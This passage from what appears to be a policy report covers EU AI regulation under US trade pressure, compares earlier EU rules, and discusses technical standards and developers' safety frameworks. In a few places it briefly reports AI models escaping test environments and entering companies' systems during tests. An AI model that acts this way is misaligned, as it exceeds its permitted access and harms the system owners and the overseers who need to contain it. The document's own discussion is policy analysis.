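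If military advantage comes slowly, sales matter much more. An army needs years to buy equipment and train people to use it. Meanwhile, developers have to keep paying for new models, and revenue from European customers helps. A government that needs allies also has a reason to accept some of their rules. Aschenbrenner himself wanted to bring allies into the American project, partly because they are part of the chip supply chain.

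Accidents could give even rival states a shared interest in rules. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger every other state. The summer's incidents were far less serious, but American computers were among the targets. The US government therefore has its own reasons to want developers to contain their models, and it would lose little by letting European regulators ask for the same. But it could also agree on containment rules with China alone, unless European governments had test results or equipment that the two countries needed.

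## Earlier EU rules that held or retreated under foreign pressure

A foreign government that dislikes a European rule can put pressure on the EU by retaliating against carmakers or farmers unconnected to the rule. The EU has faced such pressure since the 1980s, over rules on subjects as different as beef and app stores. The table compares eight cases.

| Rule | What it demanded | Main opponents | Retaliation | What the EU did | What companies did |
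|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hormone-treated beef, on imports from 1989 | No meat from cattle given growth hormones | US and Canadian governments | Tariffs, with approval from the World Trade Organization (WTO) from 1999 | Kept the ban | Some exporters raised untreated cattle for Europe |
| REACH, 2006 | Safety data on chemicals before sale | US government, chemical industry | Complaints at the WTO, but no formal case | Softened the draft, then kept the law | Registered their chemicals |
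| GDPR, 2016 | Limits on the use of personal data | Technology companies, US officials | None | Kept the law, but proposed loosening it in 2025 | Often applied parts of it worldwide |
| Court rulings on data transfers, 2015 and 2020 | Adequate protection for data sent to the US | US government, technology companies | None | Struck down two arrangements, approved a third | Kept sending data under other contracts |
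| Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Digital Services Act (DSA), 2022 | Openness to rivals, action on illegal content | US government, large platforms | Tariff threats, visa bans | Kept the laws, imposed fairly small fines | Made many changes only in Europe |
| Emissions trading for foreign flights, 2012 | Allowances for flights to and from Europe | US, China, India, Russia and others | Delayed Airbus orders, bans on compliance | Exempted long-distance flights | Mostly complied |
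| Corporate due-diligence law, 2024 | Checks for abuses in supply chains | US and Qatari governments, European businesses | Threats over gas and trade | Narrowed and delayed the law | Lobbied before any duties applied |
| AI Act's high-risk duties, 2024 | Risk controls for AI in hiring, credit and similar uses | Technology companies, European businesses, US officials | General tariff threats | Delayed the duties to 2027 and 2028 | Lobbied before any duties applied |

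### Rules that held

The EU's ban on hormone-treated beef survived US tariffs. WTO judges ruled in 1998 that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment, and the next year arbitrators allowed the US to retaliate by up to $116.8 million a year. The US put 100% tariffs on Roquefort cheese, truffles and other foods. The tariffs hurt some French farmers but affected less than a thousandth of EU exports to the US. The EU commissioned new studies, kept the ban and in 2009 began to settle the dispute by opening a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle. Some American ranchers raised separate herds for that quota, but most American cattle still got hormones, so the ban changed very little outside Europe.

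REACH, the EU's chemicals law, requires companies to register any chemical they make in the EU or import into it in quantities of a tonne or more a year. The Bush administration lobbied against it alongside the American chemical industry, but in 2003 the leaders of Germany, France and the UK also wrote to the Commission to defend their own chemical companies. Before adopting the law in 2006, the EU reduced the testing requirements for chemicals sold in small quantities, and it is hard to say how much of that change was due to US lobbying. Foreign manufacturers then registered their products through representatives in Europe, and South Korea and Turkey passed similar laws.

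American lobbying had a clearer effect on an early draft of the GDPR. Before publishing its proposal in 2012, the Commission removed a clause that would have limited when companies could hand Europeans' data to foreign authorities. The European Parliament restored a version of it after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, and the final law includes one. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening both the GDPR and the AI Act, in a package that Eunews (2025) said "already winks at US multinationals".

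### Rules that gave way

From 2012 the EU required airlines to surrender emission allowances for every flight to or from a European airport, including the part of the journey outside Europe. On a flight from San Francisco to Frankfurt, most of the emissions occurred where the EU had no authority. The EU's top court upheld the rule, and the Commission estimated that it would cost only a few euros per passenger. More than 1,200 airlines reported their emissions as required, but ten Chinese and Indian airlines refused.

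Nearly all the foreign airlines complied with the rule to keep their access to the EU market. That leverage did not work on their governments, which did much more damage to the rule than the airlines did. China told its airlines not to take part and held up Airbus orders worth billions of dollars. The US Senate voted unanimously to let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply. Airbus and several European airlines then asked the leaders of France, Germany, Spain and the UK to intervene. In November 2012 the Commission proposed exempting flights to and from other continents for a year, saying this would give time for talks on a global scheme. The EU later extended the exemption several times.

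The due-diligence law would have made large companies look for and address human-rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. It covered foreign companies with more than 450 million euros of turnover in the EU. Qatar's energy minister threatened in December 2024 to stop selling gas to Europe if the law led to large fines, and ExxonMobil campaigned against the law. In a joint trade statement with the US in August 2025, the EU promised to try to keep the law from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. The US was still demanding weaker "green and digital rules" that November, according to eNCA's *US tells EU to rethink tech rules to secure lower steel duties*.

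The law also had powerful opponents within the EU. The Commission proposed the first cuts in February 2025, months before the trade statement, and that May both Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany and President Emmanuel Macron of France called for scrapping the law. The version that the EU adopted in February 2026 applies from July 2029. It covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros of turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Foreign pressure probably made the cuts deeper, but the Commission would very likely have proposed some without it.

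### The court rulings on data transfers

EU privacy law lets companies send personal data abroad only if it remains adequately protected there. After complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner, the Court of Justice in 2015 struck down an arrangement for transfers to the US, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement. The judges objected mainly to the reach of American surveillance and the lack of remedies for Europeans. Neither the Commission nor the US government could bargain with the court, so they had to find terms it might accept.

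In October 2022 President Biden signed an order that limited electronic surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and set up a review body for complaints from Europeans. The Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. This is the only case in the table in which the US government changed its security practice to satisfy a European rule. But a president can revoke the order. Companies had also kept sending data under standard contracts until the new arrangement was approved. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe, but it stayed even after Ireland's regulator fined it 1.2 billion euros in 2023.

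The Centre for European Reform criticises a double standard in these rulings. European courts have found that some member states' surveillance also violates fundamental rights, yet data still flows freely to those countries.

### The Digital Markets and Digital Services Acts

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content. In 2025 the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million euros under the DMA, and X 120 million euros under the DSA. Fortune (2025) reported that it also fined Google 2.95 billion euros under older competition law.

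The Trump administration considers these laws discriminatory and has linked them to its 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium. On 24 November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if the EU rolled back its technology rules, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). The Commission fined X on 5 December.

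In December the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists SAP, DHL and Mistral AI among the companies the office named. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the US. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

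The Commission kept both laws and continued to enforce them. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in April 2026 that the EU could not "give anything that concerns our legislation" but was ready to talk (Euronews, 2026). In June the Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while it investigated whether blocking them abused Meta's dominant position (Mayer Brown, *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?*, 2026). On 23 July it fined Google 890 million euros under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and restricting how app developers steer customers to offers outside its app store.

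President Trump announced the next day that he would "immediately" open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law lets the US impose tariffs if it finds that another country's practices are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. Trump said the fines would be "entirely reversed" (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*).

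An announcement alone does not start a Section 301 case. The trade representative still has to publish a notice, define the scope and invite comments before deciding on tariffs (TrendForce, 2026). Trump had already threatened such a case in September 2025 (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). ITIF, a Washington think tank, had also argued for one in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). But on 28 November 2026 a Townhall opinion piece, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging the president to open it. The investigation of digital rules therefore seems to have remained a threat for at least four months.

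The US went much further in another Section 301 case, proposing on 25 November tariffs of up to 15% on European goods because of alleged overcapacity in cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) adds that the rate could rise to 20% if the US considers consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The case gives Washington another way to punish the EU for enforcing its digital rules, although it is not about those rules.

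Some signs suggest that the Commission has softened its enforcement. In September 2025 it held back the Google decision for several days after an objection from Šefčovič, who was then trying to secure lower American tariffs on cars. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or about $40 billion for Google's parent company, so the fine of July 2026 was about 2.5% of the maximum. Small fines have other explanations, though, such as the newness of the law. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen was to take charge of a dialogue with Washington about digital proceedings against American companies, according to a Handelsblatt report carried in *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026).

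If this was softening, it did not satisfy the US government. In October the Commission told member states that the US still would not lower steel tariffs unless the EU eased DMA enforcement, according to a Politico report quoted by the digital-rights campaigner Penfrat (2026).

Companies made some of their changes only in Europe. Apple opened the iPhone to rival app stores in the EU, but at first nowhere else. Microsoft and Google had also limited changes to Europe in earlier competition cases. Microsoft sold a version of Windows without its media player only in Europe, and hardly anyone wanted it. But Apple dropped its own iPhone connector worldwide after the EU required a common charger, because building two kinds of phone would have been expensive.

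### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

The regulation that amended the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for many high-risk uses were due to begin. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028.

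Late technical standards are one cause. World Commerce Review reports that they were due in April 2025, but that by June 2026 the Commission had not officially recognised any, and most of the bodies that would certify products were not yet authorised. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

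European businesses also lobbied hard. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had already blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation for much of Europe's economic weakness. Csernatoni adds that industry and member states had been lobbying for more flexible AI rules since the original negotiations.

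The evidence for American pressure is mostly timing. Vice President Vance told Europeans to ease their technology rules in February 2025, and the Commission presented its proposal less than a week before Lutnick's visit to Brussels. Reuters reported that the delay followed pushback from big technology companies. But the Commission must have begun drafting the proposal well before the visit, and Lutnick mainly complained about the DMA. In April 2026, American official Jacob Helberg blamed the DMA for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with the EU on AI leadership and competitiveness.

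The EU's choice of which duties to delay is better evidence. The delayed high-risk rules fall on employers, banks and manufacturers, many of them European. The duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on American developers, and the EU kept both these duties and the Commission's powers to enforce them on schedule, although the companies' letter had asked it to pause these duties too. If American pressure had been the main cause of the delay, the EU would more likely have delayed the rules for American developers, and left the DMA unchanged only if it could not change both.

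Postponing the duties on model providers was also harder to justify on practical grounds because the Code of Practice was finished. World Commerce Review concludes that public sources cannot settle how much foreign pressure contributed to the delay. That pressure may have made some governments more willing to accept a delay they already wanted, but domestic causes explain the details better.

### What predicts a retreat

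The EU has kept its beef ban for decades despite opposition from two foreign governments, so such opposition is not enough to make it retreat. The amount at stake seems to matter more. American tariffs on cheese hurt a few farmers, whereas China's delay of Airbus orders threatened a large employer in four of the EU's biggest countries.

Divided member states make such threats more effective. Germany and France both turned against the due-diligence law, while no large member state campaigned to bring back hormone-treated beef. Division also stops new measures more easily than it undoes old ones. The Commission proposed a common digital tax in 2018 but shelved it to allow time for global talks. When EU leaders discussed the idea again in November 2026, France, Denmark, Spain and Italy supported it and Ireland strongly opposed it, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ αντιτίθενται στον ψηφιακό φόρο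 που συζητά η ΕΕ* (2026). A tax needs unanimity, so Ireland can block it alone. Weakening an existing law such as the AI Act requires a Commission proposal and majorities in both Parliament and the Council.

Allies inside the country applying the pressure help a rule survive. American privacy campaigners supported the GDPR, and American start-ups stand to gain from the DMA. When the US threatened European companies over digital rules, Luther Lowe of the start-up investor Y Combinator called the move a "disappointing betrayal" of small technology companies, according to a report on LexisNexis. US environmental groups defended the airline rule, but American airlines and both parties in the Senate opposed it.

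The rules on flights and supply chains, where the EU retreated, also both covered conduct largely outside Europe. That made it easier for foreign governments to call them an intrusion. The beef ban and REACH, by contrast, concern products that people buy in Europe.

None of this is close to a proven pattern. Only five of the cases had a fairly clear result before the AI Act. Three rules held and two gave way. A feature unrelated to the outcome, and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, would still match all five results by chance one time in 32. Someone who tried ten such features would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

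The cases are also famous ones, chosen because they involved a public fight. They exclude the many product rules that foreign companies followed without complaint, and the rules that the EU never proposed for fear of retaliation. In its 2025 trade deal, for example, the EU promised not to let telecoms companies charge American platforms for network traffic. This was a concession even though the EU had no law to repeal.

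### What this suggests for frontier AI

The rules for frontier models have more support abroad than the airline rule did, and in this they resemble the GDPR. California has a transparency law for the same developers, leading Democrats in Congress want incident reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice. The US government has objected loudly to European technology rules in general, but it is not known to have opposed the AI Office's questions about models escaping their test environments. A duty to answer such questions is therefore unlikely to start a trade war.

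If the EU ordered the withdrawal of a leading American model, the developer would have good reason to ask Washington for help, and Washington could make the EU pay far more than any fine would bring in. The EU sold about 530 billion euros of goods to the US in 2024. Raising the proposed tariff from 15% to 20% would add about 27 billion euros a year in duties if it applied to all of those goods and sales did not fall. Exemptions would reduce that, but even half would be about ten times the largest fine the Commission could impose on Anthropic in early 2027, which is 1.5 billion dollars.

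Member states are divided over AI as well. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for large models during the final negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, partly to protect companies like Mistral. The Commission decides individual fines without a vote by member states, but they can lobby it. They may now be less inclined to ask it for restraint. After the American midterm elections, many governments became less afraid of a clash with Trump, according to diplomats and experts cited in topontiki.gr's *Έτοιμοι για ευθεία σύγκρουση με Τραμπ οι Ευρωπαίοι ηγέτες* (2026). debater.gr's *Η Ευρώπη κοντράρει τον Τραμπ* reports that diplomats thought earlier concessions had brought the EU little.

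If the EU retreats on frontier AI, it will probably do so by weakening enforcement. Parliament would have to vote in public to repeal Article 55, but the AI Office could ask for less, take longer or never propose a fine. The delayed Google decision became known only because someone told the press. Outsiders would find it even harder to notice that the Office had decided not to send a request for information.

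So far the EU has come under more pressure over app stores and social media than over the most capable models. The argument from capabilities implies the opposite, which suggests that American hostility to European technology rules has had other causes, such as fines and lost advertising revenue. But by the end of 2026 the Commission had enforced the DMA for more than two years and had not yet fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. The comparison will be more informative once the Commission has tried to make an American developer take an expensive step to comply with those rules.

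Better models could also give the US a threat it did not have in the older disputes. It could cut off Europe's access to them. The cost of steel tariffs to Europe does not depend on how good AI is, but losing American models would hurt more as European companies came to depend on them, and with each new generation that European suppliers could not match. The June export order against Anthropic was unrelated to European rules, but a future order could be aimed at them.

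## Technical standards as a channel of influence

Tariffs and export orders put pressure on governments and companies, but they do little against a technical standard that engineers in thirty countries have voted for and companies have already written into their contracts. If standards give Europe influence that doesn't depend on what a developer earns there, they partly answer the argument from capabilities.

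### From a request to a legal presumption

Since 1985 many EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. In February 2026 the European Commission explained how this works for AI, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write standards for particular articles of a law. It sent its first request on AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
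2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts join through national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Commission officials attend, but they do not vote or draft.
3. The national bodies invite public comments on each draft and then vote on the final text. Larger countries' votes count for more.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
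5. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

Companies may ignore a harmonised standard and show in another way that they comply. Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

An EU regulation of 2022 reserves the decisive votes on standards requested by the European Commission for national bodies from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area. An American developer can send experts to JTC 21 through a national body but has no vote of its own. All 34 national members of CEN must adopt the finished European standards as their own, including the British, Swiss and Turkish bodies, which lack those decisive votes. Outside the EU's legal system, however, meeting these standards creates no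 presumption that a company has complied with the AI Act.

### The international committee

SC 42 is JTC 21's worldwide counterpart. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set it up in 2017 under their joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1. The American standards organisation ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat.

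Every participating country in SC 42 has one vote, whatever its size. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries voted, a draft would need 27 votes in favour, and 11 against would block it. The EU has no vote, but in that case 11 of its member states could block a draft together. In practice, each national body follows its own experts, some of whom may work for the local offices of American companies.

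The two committees exchange texts under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and a similar agreement between IEC and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European standards can refer to international ones or adopt them in full, and the EU prefers international standards where they fit its law.

China has used technical standards to gain influence. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that speakers at a press conference organised by China's market regulator on 24 November 2026 said the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for machine learning, developed under Chinese leadership. They called it an important technical basis for assessing compliance with European requirements. That probably overstates its legal weight, since a standard gives no presumption of conformity unless it is cited in the Official Journal. Even so, China got a text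 into European use without threatening anyone's market access.

### Why a standard can outlast market power

In 1979 Britain published BS 5750, a standard for managing quality in manufacturing. ISO based its 9000 series on it in 1987, and hundreds of thousands of organisations are now certified under ISO 9001. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell over the same decades, but companies kept using the standard.

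Once organisations have adopted a technical standard, they have good reason to keep it. Buyers ask for the certificate in tenders, and auditors train their staff to check compliance. If 10,000 organisations had adopted a standard and moving to an incompatible one cost each of them $25,000, the change would cost $250 million in total. The first organisations to move would also hold a certificate their customers did not recognise. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but a revision usually keeps most of the familiar structure.

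Trade law also helps standards carry influence abroad, because a World Trade Organization agreement requires governments to base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A European idea that gets into an ISO standard can therefore reach the laws of countries that never considered copying the AI Act. The agreement applies to goods, so it matters more for AI in machinery or medical devices than for a model sold as an online service.

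Influence through technical standards does not depend on a developer's European revenue or on how capable its models are. The difficulty is getting European ideas into the text of international standards.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including how to assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct faults. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic announced one in January 2025, although no law required either company to get one. Each organisation chooses which activities its certificate covers. Amazon's covered only certain AI services, so a full count of certificates would not show how much AI work follows the standard.

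The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It decided the standard was unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 and EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
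| Objective | Responsible management of AI in line with the organisation's own aims | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's objectives | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Legal effect in the EU | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 200 disabled applicants a year and none of them finds out. The company may see this as a small risk, since nobody will sue and its clients are content. Under the AI Act's definition of risk, the harm to the applicants counts even if it never costs the company anything. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess effects on individuals and society, but leaves it much more freedom than the Act does to decide how to respond.

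The two standards overlap enough for a certified company to reuse some of its paperwork in Europe. Still, the case is weak evidence of European influence through SC 42. European countries helped write the main international standard for managing AI, but the result did not fit European law, partly because SC 42 finished the standard before the EU adopted the final Act.

### One standard cited, the rest late

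EN 18286 went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation of the AI Act*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, more than three years after the first request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner*, a law firm's bulletin of 2 December 2026, describes it as the first harmonised standard supporting the Act.

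It covers only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. The others include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which are where providers most need technical detail. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly to give the committee time to finish.

The drafts had problems well before the original deadline. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and objected to their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. JTC 21 also works by consensus, which takes time when experts disagree about unsettled subjects such as bias or robustness. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would speed up the work.

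The Commission could bypass the committee by writing "common specifications" itself under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, but might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### No harmonised standard for frontier models

Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), a provider of general-purpose models that followed a cited standard would get the same presumption of conformity as a provider of high-risk systems. But the Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems. For models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice still serves in place of a standard.

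The Commission seems to expect the Code to remain in use for some time. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a detailed study of one commitment in the Code. The commitment requires providers to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist.

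If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models at the start of 2027, and JTC 21 took as long as it did over EN 18286, the citation would come in mid-2030. By then, a developer that replaced its leading model every six months would have released about seven more. The Code took less than a year to draft, and the Commission can update it without waiting for a vote by national standards bodies.

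A harmonised standard could leave the AI Office with less influence over developers. Following the Code gives a company no presumption of conformity, so the Office is freer to question whether the company's safeguards are good enough. If the company instead followed a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the Office would have to prove that it had broken the law despite meeting the standard.

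Audits against a management standard also have limits. An auditor can check who must approve a model's release and whether that person signed, but these checks don't show whether the model can break into a network. Anthropic had held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for about eighteen months when it disclosed that Claude models had entered three companies' systems during tests. The standard contains no test of whether a model can escape, so the incidents don't show that the auditors were careless.

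Standards could still help with frontier testing if they covered how testers report their results. For example, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. A standard could require testers to report the number of attempts, the tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. These requirements would remain useful after the attack became too easy to be worth testing.

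### Who writes the texts

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies. But in a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched two months later, civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

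Both counts could be right, because a self-employed consultant with a technology company as a client might count as independent in one and as a corporate representative in the other. The European Commission has no official statistics that would settle this. The committee's internal platform shows it only which national body appointed an expert, so an employee of an American company in Munich would appear as a German delegate.

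CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents from outsiders, and the Commission argues that publishing drafts and minutes would harm the two bodies' commercial interests. A group's complaint about this secrecy led to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In an April 2026 letter, she called these issues significant, given the standards' legal status and possible impact on fundamental rights (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). That November, she asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

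Headcounts are only a rough guide to who shapes a standard. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. But the EU gives the four officially recognised stakeholder organisations a total of only about 4.2 million euros a year for work on standards in every subject. A large developer can afford several full-time specialists for AI alone.

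The Commission rejects, for standard-setting, the strict conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge. This concern is reasonable, and companies are also more likely to use a standard that their own engineers helped to write. But if those engineers mainly write down what their employers already do, the standard changes very little and gives Europe little influence, even if it is widely used.

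### Norms from developers and the US government

Developers can agree on a technical norm much faster than any committee can. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting AI models to other software. OpenAI and Google announced support for it within six months. No national body voted on it. Companies building AI agents had a practical reason to adopt it, since their products would then work with everyone else's.

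The US government encourages this kind of industry-led work. In early 2026 its testing centre, then called CAISI, began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and how they prove their identity to other systems. One aim of the initiative was American leadership in international standards bodies, so it may compete with European proposals both inside and outside SC 42.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the main industry body working on dangerous capabilities. It publishes guidance on testing models and managing severe risks. Its members have the models, the test results and the staff who invent new methods, so it can follow the technology more closely than JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI. But its members also decide how demanding the guidance should be, and following it gives a company no legal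 protection in Europe.

The EU has already built on norms like these. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before work on the Code began in 2024. The Code turned that practice into a commitment, and a regulator receives the results and can question them. In this case, Europe had some influence over how companies used a method it did not invent.

### Where European influence is likely to last

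Europe's influence through standards is most likely to last in ordinary products that contain AI, such as recruitment software, medical devices and industrial machines. Makers of these products need certificates, their customers want familiar ones, and national standards bodies keep their votes even if the model inside the product becomes more capable. Even there, Europe has yet to gain most of this influence. By early December 2026, EN 18286 had been citable for less than two months, and the postponed high-risk duties had not begun.

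Europe's prospects of influencing frontier models through standards are much weaker. No harmonised standard covers these models, the best testers mostly work elsewhere, and a three-year drafting process becomes less useful as new models arrive more often. The argument from capabilities holds up well here. Europe could limit the loss of influence by asking JTC 21 for standards on incident reports and test records, which change more slowly than the tests themselves, and by leaving dangerous capabilities to the Code.

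## Whether the AI Act has changed conduct and law outside Europe

If European rules remain influential, the Code of Practice should be changing what developers do, for customers outside Europe as well as within it. Other governments should also be borrowing from the EU's rules.

### Who signed the Code

In September 2026 *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were not on the list. In April the Commission had listed 28 full signatories. By September eight of them were no longer listed and one company had been added, but none of these nine was a frontier developer.

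xAI said that the Code's copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, and said the Code went far beyond the Act.

Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence that a company changed its conduct. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, so a company had a reason to sign even if it already did most of what the Code requires. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If it did, the EU had leverage over them in 2025.

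### What developers already did

Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Seven of the twelve have signed at least the Code's safety chapter, but Meta, Nvidia, Naver, Magic and G42 have not, so companies evidently have reasons besides the Code to publish frameworks.

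The developers claim some credit for the Code. Anthropic writes that the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI says its safety work helped inform a workable Code. The dates support these claims, although both companies have an interest in presenting the rules as their own invention. When the duties began in August 2025, Anthropic's policy was almost two years old and OpenAI had already revised its own.

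### Harmful manipulation

Better evidence would be something that the Code requires and other rules do not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the Code providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 covers largely the same risks but leaves out manipulation.

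Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the European duties began. It attributed the update to work with outside experts and lessons from earlier versions. The threshold remained in the April 2026 version, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Thirteen months later, it included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy both California and the EU.

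Anthropic also has separate documents for regulators and for its voluntary policy. When it introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, mainly for SB 53, it did not mention manipulation among the risks covered. By July 2026 it did mention manipulation, although its voluntary policy still had no threshold for that risk.

This is fairly good evidence that the EU changed what developers cover, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic, where manipulation appears in the document for regulators but not among the main risks in the voluntary one. It is less clear whether developers now test their models differently. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not set capability tiers for it, as it has for the other three risks. It also thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

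### Which changes apply worldwide

OpenAI sells much the same models in Europe and America, so a safeguard added during training usually reaches customers in both. It can more easily limit paperwork to one region. OpenAI says in its framework that it will update its safety report on a model covered by the AI Act if it has reason to think the risks are no longer acceptable, and that it will consider an update every six months. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". These provisions apply only to the EU, but if reviewers in Dublin found a serious fault, OpenAI would probably fix it for everyone.

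OpenAI uses the same kind of report to comply with both laws. It also publishes details in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests, as it did before the Code. The reports to the AI Office are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they contain better evidence than the old system cards.

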